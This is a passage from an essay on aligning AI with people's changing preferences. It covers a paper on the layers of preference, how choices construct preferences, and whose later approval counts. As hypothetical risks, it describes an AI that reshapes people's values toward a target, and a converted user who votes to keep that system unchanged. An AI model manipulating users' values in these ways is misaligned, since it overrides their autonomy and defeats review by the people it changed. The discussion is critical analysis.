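In a later workshop paper, *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) apply the idea of changing rewards more broadly. They treat alignment as the problem of governing how AI systems affect the development of people's preferences. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values. The exerciser's wish to stay on the sofa belongs to the first layer, and her idea of herself as someone who keeps her plans belongs to the third. Both are real preferences, so an AI can't settle the conflict by finding out which one she has.

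They also argue that people construct preferences through interaction. After a difficult choice, people often value what they chose more highly than before, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. People can also rank two things differently when asked to choose between them than when asked to price them. An AI that asks the exerciser what she wants may therefore help produce her answer. If so, designers can't avoid influence altogether and have to decide which kinds to allow.

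Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that remain coherent, that people endorse on reflection, and that rest on sound knowledge. They also want limits on manipulation, and they want people to become more capable when the future is uncertain. They point out that societies already make judgements of this kind. Without first having to identify anyone's ideal self, schools deliberately encourage fairness and tolerance, health campaigns try to reduce people's desire to smoke, and medical ethics distinguishes a patient's autonomous choice from a coerced one.

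These precedents are encouraging, but the conditions can conflict. Huck could become more coherent by suppressing his sympathy for Jim, and, judging by his creed, he would then endorse the change. "Endorse on reflection" also doesn't specify which self endorses. Deborah will come to love whichever child she has, and will then endorse having had that child.

Treating alignment as a control problem carries its own risk, because an AI with a target for someone's values would have a reason to change the person to match it, much as a thermostat changes a room's temperature. It would be safer to treat the conditions as limits on an AI's influence than as goals for it to pursue. The AI could then help Diana when she asked, without trying to turn her into the best possible version of herself.

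### Who can still object

An AI that followed any of these proposals would need a way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation, and a rule for whose later approval counts. Its designers would therefore still be choosing a standpoint when they settled these questions, though in some proposals a bad choice is easier to correct. If an assistant's waiting period turns out to be too long for Alice, its users can shorten it next month. It may be impossible to correct the mistake once an AI has fixed the future according to one mistaken set of values.

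Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. People manage to help friends whose preferences change without any theory of what would be optimal, and societies hold elections even though theorists have proved that no voting method has every property one might want. The comparison with friends is fair for an AI that orders someone's dinner but weaker for one that talks to millions of people every day and can predict how each will respond, because a friend's influence is limited by her time, her skill and the other people in one's life. Tan and colleagues prefer many systems with separate roles to one that serves all of humanity, and that arrangement would preserve some of those limits.

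Revising a bad rule also requires somebody who still thinks it is bad. After the AI has converted Bob, he is delighted with it and votes to keep it unchanged. Reviewers who asked only current users would count his satisfaction as a success. They would also need to hear from people the system had not influenced, and to know what Bob said before he met it, or they could not tell that his views had changed. His earlier statements would not automatically prevail, since he might have changed his mind for good reasons.
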